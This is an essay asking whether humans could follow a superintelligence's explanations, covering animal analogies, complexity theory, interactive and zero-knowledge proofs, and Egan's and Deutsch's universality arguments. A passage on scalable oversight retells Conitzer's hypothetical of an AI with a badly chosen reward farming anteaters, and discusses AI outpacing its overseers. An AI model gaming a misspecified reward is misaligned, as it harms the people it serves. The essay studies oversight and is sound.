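# Whether humans could follow superintelligent reasoning once it is explained

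## The comparison with dogs, and what following an argument means

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Most writing on the subject is about what such a mind would do and whether people could control it. A narrower question is whether people could follow its reasons for a conclusion that no person could have reached, if it explained them as clearly as it could.

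Some writers compare people with dogs to argue that humans could not follow superintelligent reasoning even if it were explained. No dog will ever invent calculus, and more time, faster thinking or a million other dogs would not help, because dogs lack some kind of thinking that people have. There is also little reason to suppose that people have every kind of thinking there is. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization, and that they filled the niche because they got there first. If Bostrom is right, there may be kinds of thinking that people lack entirely, and a machine that had them would compare to us roughly as we compare to dogs.

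Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Four years later, Bostrom asked on a mailing list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if sped up enough. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered that speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given period without improving its solutions, and that a dog uploaded to a computer would still be a dog after millennia.

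### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In chapter 3 of his book, Bostrom turned this point into a classification of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and capable of a vastly better kind of thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as a mind that carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster or better at the tasks people can do.

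Bostrom needs the animal comparison for the quality form of superintelligence. Anybody can picture improvements in speed and numbers, but a large pack of fast dogs has both and still cannot prove theorems. Minds must therefore differ in some further respect, and they can differ in it a great deal. This argument that differences of quality exist is hard to reject, but it leaves open how far above us the next such difference lies and what life is like for those below it.

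Bostrom also distinguishes each form's "direct reach", the tasks it is especially good at, from its "indirect reach". Any of the three could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. Dogs have no comparable indirect reach. A human civilization may have it, but building a machine that solves a problem is different from understanding the solution.

In an extract that Pollock quotes, Bostrom describes the problems that a quality superintelligence could solve but a loosely organised crowd of smaller minds could not. These problems have many complex interdependencies and cannot be broken into steps that can be checked separately. They might require concepts too deep for present-day people to "discover or use effectively". Bostrom thinks some problems in art and strategy might be of this kind, and perhaps some in science. He also speculates that philosophy has progressed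 slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it, so that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs.

The wording leaves open whether people could follow an explanation. A person might be unable to discover an idea, or to do much with it, and still follow someone who explained it. Mathematical proofs also fit the description poorly in one respect, because a finished proof comes in steps that a reader can check one at a time, however tangled the search for it was.

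### Versions in which explanation fails too

Tim Urban went further than Bostrom in a 2015 post on his blog Wait But Why. He wrote that a chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper but will never understand that people built it, because it takes anything so large to be part of nature. He drew a staircase of intelligence and imagined a machine two steps above us, which in his drawing is about as far as we are above the chimpanzee. He concluded that we could never comprehend what that machine can do, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". He was more cautious in a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, where he said only that we might not understand what it did.

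Urban's conclusion depends on the staircase. He stipulates that the two gaps are equally large but gives no reason why equally large gaps must have the same effect. In his account, the chimpanzee cannot form the thought that anybody built the tower. A person who hears that a machine built something has already formed that thought, even if they understand nothing else about the thing.

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2022) offers more evidence. He writes that "We should not be expected to teach calculus to a cat", and asks why we should then expect machines to explain things to us. Part of his case is that a human brain has around 100 trillion synapses and a cat's around 10 trillion, while language models were growing, by his crude estimate, about tenfold a year and would pass the human figure before the decade ended. These figures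 do little to support his conclusion, because a tenfold difference in connections doesn't by itself indicate whether one side can explain something to the other.

Schwartz's example from particle physics is stronger. Physicists train neural networks on simulated data to recognise unstable particles, such as top quarks, from the debris they decay into, and the networks clearly beat methods built on physicists' own knowledge. Researchers can extract a few meaningful quantities from such a network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone, and Schwartz expects the unexplained remainder to grow. This is decent evidence that a system can be right for reasons nobody manages to extract from it. But these networks output only a label, with no argument to follow. A system that tries to explain its answers is a different case, and Schwartz's essay includes an early example in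 Minerva, a Google language model that answered science questions and showed its working in text and equations.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses ants for the comparison. He imagines humans whose purpose is to serve ants. After much effort, the humans manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but when a fungus starts killing the colonies, they cannot explain infectious disease. He suggests that a superintelligence might likewise do things to us that we could not understand even afterwards. Conitzer does not try to establish that the gap between a superintelligence and us would be as wide as the gap between us and ants. He grants that people may criticise the analogy but adopts it for his chapter, and he suspects that many researchers who hope to align superintelligent AI with human wishes have something less extreme in mind.

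### Where the comparison breaks

A dog cannot invent calculus. It also cannot check someone else's calculus, learn the subject from a teacher, or understand the questions calculus answers, such as how fast a falling ball is moving at one instant. These four failures always occur together in dogs, so they are easy to mistake for one.

People can often follow reasoning they could not have produced. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus in the seventeenth century, and teenagers now learn it every year, though hardly any of them could have invented it. So being unable to produce an argument doesn't imply being unable to follow it, and humans might be able to follow a superintelligence's work even if no human could have produced it.

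The natural reply is that Newton and the teenager have the same kind of brain. Schwartz makes this point against the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues, who had argued that a machine that understands something should be able to pass the knowledge on to a person. According to an old saying, you do not understand a scientific idea until you can explain it to a child. Schwartz answers that a child and a Nobel laureate have identical cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales, so a successful explanation between them is little evidence that one would succeed across a real gap in capacity.

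This point is fair but limited. The classroom is a counterexample to the inference, but it doesn't prove that every gap between minds resembles the one between Newton and a student. Still, dogs can't follow the lesson partly because nobody has a language in which to teach it to them, and that reason doesn't apply to people. People have languages, writing and mathematical notation, and they extend these when they prove inadequate. This is one reason some writers hold that the human mind is general enough to understand anything.

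### Five levels of following

"Following" an argument can mean several things, and a person may manage one without another. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is short enough to show the differences. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number, N, which has at least one prime factor, as every whole number above 1 does. That factor cannot be on the list, because dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So every finite list of primes leaves one out. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list.

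1. Understanding the claim. A child who knows what a prime is can see what it means for the primes never to run out, long before meeting any proof.
2. Having good reason to believe it. A competent teacher's word will do, and so will the knowledge that mathematicians have examined the proof for more than two thousand years. The believer need not have seen a single step.
3. Checking its steps. The reader goes line by line and confirms that N must have a prime factor and that each division leaves 1. Someone can do all this correctly and still feel that the "add 1" came out of a hat.
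4. Grasping why it is true. The reader sees that adding 1 puts N just past a multiple of every listed prime at once. Such a reader can rebuild the proof after forgetting it, and knows that subtracting 1 would have served as well, provided the product is greater than 2.
5. Using its ideas on new problems. Some primes, such as 3, 7 and 11, leave a remainder of 3 when one divides them by 4. To show that these never run out, multiply a list of them together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The result also leaves a remainder of 3, so its prime factors cannot all be of the sort that leaves 1, and at least one is new to the list. A reader at home with the idea will also notice where it stops working. For primes that leave a remainder of 1, start with 5 and form 4 × 5 + 1. That gives 21, whose factors 3 and 7 are both of the wrong sort.

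The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but someone can manage a harder item without an easier one. A mathematician, for example, may grasp why a theorem is true from a conversation and never check the details. Dogs achieve none of the five. Taken literally, Urban's claim is that people would do no better with a superintelligence's ideas. It is more plausible that they would get partway, for example by being able to check an argument but not see why it works.

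Computers have made it easier to believe a theorem without checking its proof. A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a program to check it against fixed rules. People and AI systems write such proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Once the kernel has accepted a proof of Euclid's theorem, someone who understands the theorem's statement and trusts the kernel has excellent reason to believe the theorem. But they haven't checked any of the steps themselves or learned anything about why there are infinitely many primes.

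### Which people, and how soon

The word "humans" is as vague as "follow". It can mean any adult, the best specialists, or a scientific community that works on a problem over generations. DragonGod's *why do people think humans are stupid* started a forum discussion of the idea that a motivated, well-equipped and intelligent person could grasp anything, given enough time. One commenter asked whether this was true of a person with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at exactly what point it became true.

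The claim that humans could follow superintelligent reasoning once it is explained is hard to defend if "humans" means any adult, since many adults will never check a page of graduate mathematics, however patiently someone explains it. The claim is much easier to defend for specialists, and easier still for a community, whose members can divide a long argument among themselves, write down what they learn and train successors who start from there. The comparison with dogs is also weakest for a community, because dogs pass no notation on to later generations. But the members of a community may together check every part of an argument without any one of them grasping the whole, and it is not obvious that a community can grasp why something is true if none of its members does.

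People might also be able to follow an argument eventually, but not in time to act on it. When Vinge asked whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he supposed that it might think a million times faster than its keepers. At that ratio, the machine would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to think while a keeper spent one day on a proof. The delay doesn't matter for a theorem about primes. But if the machine argues that a city should evacuate before Thursday, its explanation is useful only if specialists can check it before then.

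Being able to follow a superintelligence's reasoning also would not make people its equals. Suppose it finds in an afternoon a proof that would have taken mathematicians three centuries to find, but that they can check in a month. They could follow every one of its results and still always be behind, because it would be several problems ahead by the time they had read the last one. One commenter in DragonGod's discussion concluded that whether a machine could think a thought no human could ever understand makes no practical difference to the risks of AI. Another remarked that if an AI becomes powerful enough to destroy us, it hardly matters whether its advantage is one of kind or of degree. Both seem right about the danger of a machine outpacing us.

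Oversight is different, as Conitzer's ants illustrate. In one of his scenarios, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans have more freedom and a badly chosen reward, and they farm anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them beside the ant hill. Because ants cannot follow reasons at all, they can only forbid what they do not understand and lose the medicine, or permit it and risk the anteater farms. Overseers who could follow a reason they would never have thought of themselves could ask for it before deciding.

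## Checking an answer one could not have found

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of numbers that he believed to be prime. One of them was 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. More than two centuries later Édouard Lucas devised a test which indicated that this number has smaller factors. The test works without finding any factors, so nobody knew what they were until Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, supplied them:

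2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Cole, a professor at Columbia University, first worked out that every factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608. That ruled out most candidates. He used this and similar rules to search for factors up to sixteen million and found none, since the smaller factor is about twelve times that limit. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2⁶⁷ − 1, because x² − y² equals (x + y)(x − y) and so gives the factors at once. He again used remainders to narrow down the possible values of x until he reached 381,015,982,504, which gave him the factors.

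In *Hunting Prime Numbers*, the historian Corry retells a famous story about this result from the mathematician E. T. Bell. At a meeting in New York, Cole walked to the blackboard, worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand, multiplied the two factors beside it and sat down to applause without having said a word. He later told Bell that the search had taken "three years of Sundays". Corry warns that Bell is the only source for the three years, and that Cole's printed paper contains much more than two sums. The length of the search is therefore uncertain, but the check is easier to estimate. Multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit products and some adding, which is less than an hour's work for anybody who learned long multiplication at school.

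The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens as the numbers grow. Corry also describes how Samuel Wagstaff's team at Purdue University split a 167-digit number into factors of 80 and 87 digits in 1997, after about 100,000 hours of computer time. Checking that answer by hand takes 6,960 single-digit multiplications, about 64 times as many as Cole's, so a patient person who could never have found the factors could confirm them in a few days.

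### P, NP and certificates

Computational complexity theory makes this difference between finding and checking precise by studying how the work a problem requires grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of n symbols stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth is far steeper; at 2ⁿ steps, for example, each additional symbol doubles the work.

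P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. When the answer is "no", nothing passes the check. The question "Does this number have a factor between 1 and a billion?" is in NP, and the factor 193,707,721 is a certificate for Mersenne's number.

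Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can answer the question without help can ignore the certificate. Nobody knows whether NP contains any other questions. If it doesn't, then P = NP, and finding an answer is never harder than checking one by this theory's measure of difficulty. The claim that there is a gap between finding and checking for NP as a whole therefore depends on the unproved belief that P ≠ NP.

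Whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines is a question in NP, because the proof itself is a certificate that a computer can check quickly. If P = NP, and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, an ordinary computer could find any formal proof short enough for it to check. A superintelligence would then have little advantage in finding such proofs.

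Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported in late November that the P versus NP problem was still open and that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They added that even a proof of P = NP might not provide a shortcut fast enough to use. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent, down from 97 percent before OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

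That hypothesis dates from 1999 and concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each naming three of them, for example "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Such a setting is a certificate. Finding one by brute force can mean trying all 2ⁿ settings of n variables, and the hypothesis was that every method needs exponential time. 3-SAT is also "NP-complete", which means a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every question in NP.

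The running time of OpenAI's claimed algorithm grows more slowly than exponentially but faster than polynomially, so the result would not establish P = NP, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the hypothesis's original proposers, among the leaders of the group that is to verify and explain the proof. Aaronson already treats the hypothesis as refuted. His confidence that P ≠ NP rose from 95 back to 96 percent in November, when both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers had long seen as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

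Even a proof that P ≠ NP might not show that a particular problem is hard. Factoring, for instance, is probably not NP-complete, so it could still turn out to be easy. Basu and Sabin make the same point about the problems that protect encrypted data. Cole's example shows how hard it was to find the factors with the methods of 1903, but nobody has proved that a much better method doesn't exist.

### What a weak verifier gains by asking questions

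Certificates work better for claims that something exists, where the prover can produce the thing, than for claims that nothing does. If a 3-SAT problem has 50 variables and no solution, a list of every combination of values that fails has about 1.1 quadrillion entries. Particular problems may have a shorter proof, but nobody knows of a type of short certificate that works for every unsolvable case, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

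A verifier can learn more by asking questions that a dishonest prover cannot prepare for. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and her brother says that one is red and the other green. She shows him the balls, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He will always be right if he can see a difference, but if there is none he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give her strong evidence of a difference she cannot see.

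Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a general version of this in 1985, called interactive proofs. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has only polynomial time but can toss coins. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover must be able to convince it of a false one, except with some small probability.

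The verifier needs both the questions and the random coin flips. If its questions were predictable, the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance. That transcript would be an ordinary certificate, so the verifier could check only claims in NP.

With coins, the verifier can, as far as anyone knows, check answers to many more questions than those in NP. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to verify claims about how many solutions a problem like 3-SAT has, including the claim that it has none. Adi Shamir then extended their method to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The converse was easier to prove, because a computer with that much memory can work through all possible conversations one after another and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the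 verifier. So the questions with interactive proofs, a class called IP, are exactly those in PSPACE, and the theorem is written IP = PSPACE.

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones on an n-by-n board, so a game lasts at most n² moves. Deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position is a problem in PSPACE. Writing out a winning strategy may require a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent could try, and the number of such sequences grows exponentially. But because IP = PSPACE, a powerful prover could use a conversation of polynomial length to convince a weak verifier that the win exists, without writing out the strategy.

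### The sum-check protocol

Lund and his colleagues used a procedure now called the sum-check protocol. In a small example, the formula is g(x, y) = xy + x, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The prover claims that the values of g over all four combinations add up to 3. The values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the claim is true. The verifier could easily do this sum herself, but with 50 variables there would be 2⁵⁰ values to add, and she would need help.

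The two parties agree to calculate modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 100 counts as 3. The conversation then goes as follows.

1. The prover replaces x with an unknown X, adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, 3X. The verifier puts in the two bits and adds: 0 + 3 = 3, as the prover claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and puts it into 3X, which gives 15. The prover must now defend a smaller claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15.
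3. The prover replaces y with an unknown Y and sends g(5, Y), which is 5Y + 5. The verifier again puts in the two bits and adds: 5 + 10 = 15, as it should be.
4. The verifier picks a second random number, say 7, and puts it into 5Y + 5, which gives 40. She then calculates g(5, 7) herself. It is 5 × 7 + 5 = 40, so she accepts.

The verifier has evaluated g only once, at a point that was not among the original four. To see why this is enough, suppose the prover had claimed that the sum is 4. It could not send 3X, because 0 + 3 is not 4. It would have to send a different straight line, such as 4X, since the verifier rejects anything else. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo a prime, and 4X and 3X agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 0, the false claim goes undetected, because the prover can tell the truth from then on. If she picks any of the other 96 numbers,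 the prover has to defend another false claim. For example, at 5, 4X gives 20, while the true value is 15.

The second round works the same way. The prover needs a line whose two values add up to 20, so it cannot send the true line, 5Y + 5, and might send 10Y + 5 instead. If the verifier picks 7, this line gives 75, but she calculates that g(5, 7) is 40 and catches the prover. The prover has at most a 1 in 97 chance of escaping detection in each round, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/97, or about 2 percent, however intelligent the prover is.

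The prover must not know the random numbers before it sends its lines. If it knew that the verifier would pick 5, it could claim a sum of 4 and send 46X + 76. Modulo 97, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 5 is 15, the same as the true line's. The prover could then be honest for the rest of the conversation and the false claim would pass. People are bad at making up random numbers, so a verifier facing a much more intelligent prover should use dice.

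To apply the protocol to a 3-SAT problem, one first turns the logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "a and b" becomes ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The problem becomes a polynomial whose value is 1 for every setting that meets all the conditions and 0 for every other. Its sum over all settings is the number of solutions, so claiming that there are none means claiming that the sum is 0. The parties check the sum's remainder after division by a prime, which must be larger than any possible count because otherwise a nonzero count could leave a remainder of 0.

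With 50 variables again, none of them in more than ten conditions, the parties could use the prime 2⁶¹ − 1. The prover sends 50 polynomials with at most 11 coefficients each, or at most 550 numbers in all, instead of the list of about 1.1 quadrillion failed settings. Two different polynomials of degree at most ten can agree at no more than ten points, so across all 50 polynomials the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most 500 divided by 2⁶¹ − 1, which is less than one in four quadrillion.

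In his extension to games like Hex, Shamir had to handle statements of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move …". He turned each "there is" into a sum and each "for every" into a product, and found a way to keep the polynomials from growing too large.

### Convinced without learning why

At the end of the sum-check conversation, the verifier has overwhelming reason to believe that the problem has no solution. She has checked every step of the conversation, but those steps don't explain why the conditions conflict. The random numbers don't correspond to settings of the variables, which can only be 0 or 1. The 550 numbers would be little help in working out which conditions make the problem impossible, or whether changing one would make it solvable.

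Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff showed that a prover can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They called such a conversation a zero-knowledge proof. The colour-blind woman's test is an example, provided that she follows the rules. When her brother answers correctly, he tells her only whether she swapped the balls, which she already knew, so she never learns which ball is red.

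Suppose the prover wants to convince the verifier that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, without revealing the colouring. Before each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red countries might become blue, and puts each country's colour in a sealed envelope. The verifier picks one border and opens the envelopes for the two countries that share it. She should find two different colours. If the map has no valid colouring, at least one border must fail this test. On a map with 100 borders, she then has at least a 1 in 100 chance of catching the prover in each round, and the chance that it goes uncaught for 2,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion.

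The verifier learns nothing about the colouring, because in every round she sees two different colours picked at random. She could have produced an equally convincing record by herself, by picking a border and writing down two different colours at random. Computer scientists call a proof zero knowledge when the verifier could have generated the record of the conversation without the prover. The record would not persuade anybody else, since it could be a fake. It persuades her only because she knows that the prover sealed the envelopes before she picked a border.

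Colouring a map in this way is an NP-complete problem, so any other question in NP can be translated into one about colouring a map. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used this to show that every claim with a short certificate has a zero-knowledge proof, assuming there is secure encryption to replace the envelopes. One such claim is that a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines. A superintelligence could therefore convince mathematicians that it had proved a famous conjecture without revealing how the proof works.

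So a person can have good reason to believe a claim without any grasp of why it is true. Somebody designed this conversation to have that result, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence's proofs would have to be like this. The prover with the map could open all the envelopes. Lean proofs are a milder case, because people can study them. Aaronson assumes by default that the proofs OpenAI and Anthropic release are correct, now that the companies have repeatedly backed up their claims with Lean, but he thinks it might take years to understand them.

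### How far this answers the comparison with dogs

Interactive proofs are a clear exception to what Tim Urban's staircase suggests, that a wide enough gap in ability puts everything on the upper side out of reach. The verifier has to understand the claim, follow fixed rules, do arithmetic and roll dice, and her task doesn't become harder when the prover becomes more intelligent. People have all of these abilities, which dogs almost entirely lack. If they are enough to check a given claim, a person can check it however intelligent the prover is.

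Shamir's theorem also weakens Bostrom's suggestion that some problems, perhaps in strategy, do not break into steps that can be checked separately. A winning strategy in Hex looks like such a problem, because the value of each move depends on all the replies to it. Yet the theorem provides a series of small checks that together establish that the strategy exists. The colour-blind woman lacks a kind of perception, not just speed or patience. She can still test whether her brother has it, although no number of rounds will show her what red looks like.

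All of this requires a precisely stated claim. Hex has exact rules, and a 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, but "The city should evacuate before Thursday" is not defined that exactly. Two people could accept every relevant fact and still disagree about what would make it true. Some AI researchers hope to get around this by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but people disagree about whether that works for informal questions. Even after a claim is translated into exact terms, someone has to confirm that the translation means what people think it means. Popular AI raises this about OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, where people still had to examine the formal statement the computer had checked. If a superintelligence's claim used concepts that nobody could learn, the verifier might confirm a formula without knowing what it was about.

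Some exact claims are also beyond the reach of these methods. As far as anyone knows, many true claims have no short certificate, and some theorems may have only enormous proofs. Because IP = PSPACE, conversation with a single prover lets a verifier check claims in PSPACE but none outside that class. Nobody has even proved that conversation is better than working alone, because nobody has ruled out that P = PSPACE, in which case the verifier could answer all these questions in polynomial time without a prover.

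The prover is also an idealisation, because a real superintelligence would not have unlimited computing power. An honest prover in the sum-check protocol may have to add up every value of the formula. A large computer could do that for a formula with 50 variables, but a formula with 500 has more than 10¹⁵⁰ values, which is too many for any physical machine. A superintelligence might know through some insight that a problem of that size had no solution, but the insight wouldn't necessarily give it the numbers that the protocol requires. Without those numbers, it would have to explain the insight, and people might not be able to follow the explanation, which is the problem the protocol was supposed to avoid.

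Polynomial time can also be far too long for a person to carry out. Someone who completed one step every second, day and night, for eighty years would get through about 2.5 billion steps. If a check takes n³ steps and the input has 1,000 symbols, that is a billion steps, or about 32 years. If it takes n⁴ steps, it needs about 400 such lifetimes. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of the input, and they can be very poor guides to how much work is needed at the sizes people deal with. In an extreme case, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), a short article on an AI news site, reports that Anthropic's new algorithm for 3-SAT overtakes brute force only when the problem has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

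For most long checks, then, the verifier would be a person with a computer, which can do the billion steps of the 32-year check in about a second. But the person then has to trust the machine, the program and the source of the random numbers, just as she would have to trust Lean's kernel.

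## Whether the human mind is general enough to understand anything that can be explained

Some writers think people need never settle for checking an answer without understanding it. They defend the universality claim, which holds that any mind capable of general abstract reasoning can, given enough time and aids, understand whatever any other mind can. If it is true, the comparison with dogs fails, because people long ago crossed the only threshold that matters, the capacity for such reasoning, and a superintelligence would only be further past it. Two of the claim's best-known defenders are the Australian novelist Greg Egan and the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing.

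### Egan's argument from computers

Egan starts from a theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. A machine that adds one to a binary number, for example, needs only two rules. It starts at the right-hand end of the number. If the square holds a 1, the machine changes it to a 0 and moves one square to the left. If the square holds a 0 or is blank, the machine writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it leaves 1100 (twelve).

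Turing proved that a single machine can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. It reads a description of the other machine from its tape and follows that machine's rules step by step. A computer that could do this with enough memory is called Turing complete, and practically every computer is.

In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan points out that his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar holds for minds. His argument goes roughly as follows:

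1. A Turing-complete computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. All minds that have mastered abstract reasoning use the same basic set of general-purpose tools, and human minds have mastered it.
3. Another such mind can therefore differ from ours only in its speed and in the facts it has to hand.
4. Patience and "a very large notebook" make up for both.

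He concludes that if we met billion-year-old aliens, we could come to grips with whatever they had to say.

Egan admits that the premise about minds is a guess, unlike the premise about computers, which is a theorem. A commenter on the interview objected that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so by the same argument they should be able to understand us. Egan can reply that earthworms have not mastered abstract reasoning. But then Turing completeness supports his case less than it seems to, because so little is needed to achieve it. A patient trainer might teach a chimpanzee to follow the two rules above. With a longer table and enough tape, the chimpanzee could in principle run any program, but nobody would conclude that it could understand quantum mechanics.

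A person can run a program by hand without understanding its input or output. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to match the shapes and passes out other characters, which read like a native speaker's answers. Searle knows no Chinese and learns none by doing this.

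Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man does not. This reply doesn't help the universality claim. If Egan simulated an alien's brain by hand, the system might understand what the alien meant, but the question is whether Egan would. The simulation would also be very slow. If he took one second to work out what each synapse does, a single update of a brain with 100 trillion synapses would take him more than three million years.

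Egan probably meant something more ordinary, where the aliens explain themselves and we take notes, as a student does with a hard textbook. People do come to understand things this way, but Turing's theorem is only about carrying out rules, so it gives no reason to think note-taking will always succeed. It does support the more modest claim that anyone who can reliably follow rules could check any formal proof, given enough paper and time.

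### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch distinguishes the universality of computation from the universality of explanation. Talking to Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files II*, he said that people fail to see the second because they have not yet grasped the first. The two must differ, since Egan's Amiga was a universal computer and never explained anything. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that even an ape's brain could run a human mind given intricate enough changes to its neurons, which would mean that apes differ from us mainly in their software.

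Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) contains the fullest version of his case. Together with the interviews, it comes to something like this:

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so its hardware can limit it only in speed and memory.
2. People can make up for both with technology. If somebody builds a computer that is faster than the brain, people can use that computer.
3. The ability to create explanations is a matter of software. It comes whole or not at all, and people have it.
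4. Everything in nature is open to explanation.

It follows that no other being could explain something that people could never come to understand.

Deutsch told Patel that if some thoughts need special hardware, as a critic might say of love or mathematical insight, an artificial part could do the same job. He said the hardware would be one part of the brain, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest, so the artificial part would only have to compute the same signals.

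He grants that time and memory are real limits. Finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, for example, would in some cases take people longer than the age of the universe. But his remedy leaves it unclear who does the understanding, since a calculator multiplies faster than its owner without making the owner think any faster. Another reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* remarked that conscious understanding requires enough working memory to model several things at once, and people can hold only a few items in mind. A notebook can store the rest, but a person still has to relate the parts to one another. Enlarging working memory itself would mean altering the brain, and Deutsch's claim would then be about what people might become.

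In chapter 3 of the book, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that our brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's brain cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch answers that if Rees means we lack speed and memory, computers will help us just as pencil and paper have. If Rees means that we lack some quality of mind that no machine could supply, Deutsch thinks he is in effect appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch considers belief in a realm that only superhumans could explain no better than belief in the myth of Persephone.

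This charge seems too strong. Monkeys cannot understand electrons, but electrons aren't supernatural. Deutsch could answer that monkeys explain nothing, so they aren't evidence about beings that do explain things. His case then depends on the ability to explain being all or nothing, and he is tentative about this in chapter 7. He allows that there might be several levels of universality, but he knows of no plausible argument for them and assumes for now that people reached full universality in one jump.

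Patel argued that creativity might come in degrees. A cat may open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping onto the handle, without ever having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to have formed a theory about the handle and tested it, which would be a limited kind of creativity. If limited creativity exists, ours might be limited too. Deutsch replied that cats inherit extremely sophisticated programs for getting around places they have never seen, and that a program for jumping onto branches would also work on handles. He may be right about cats, but if he counts whatever animals work out as programming and whatever people work out as creativity, it is hard to see what observation could prove him wrong.

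When Turing called a machine universal, he had an exact definition of computation, and rival definitions turned out to cover the same calculations. Nobody has an exact definition of explanation, so nobody can prove that a universal explainer exists. A system can also be universal for one purpose but not another. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, for example, but no whole number equals one half. Deutsch's defenders can reply that people noticed the gap and invented fractions, and that this ability to extend a system is what he means by universality. That is a good reply, but the extensions people have made don't show whether there are others they are unable to make.

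Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his belief that every interesting problem is soluble. He defends the belief by saying that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must argue for it, as mathematicians did when they proved that some questions are undecidable. Even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, he said, we could write it as f(x) and study its properties, and we would be limited only in what we could predict. He is right to ask for an argument, but the lack of one doesn't establish that every interesting problem is soluble.

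### Adults who have not learned what others explain

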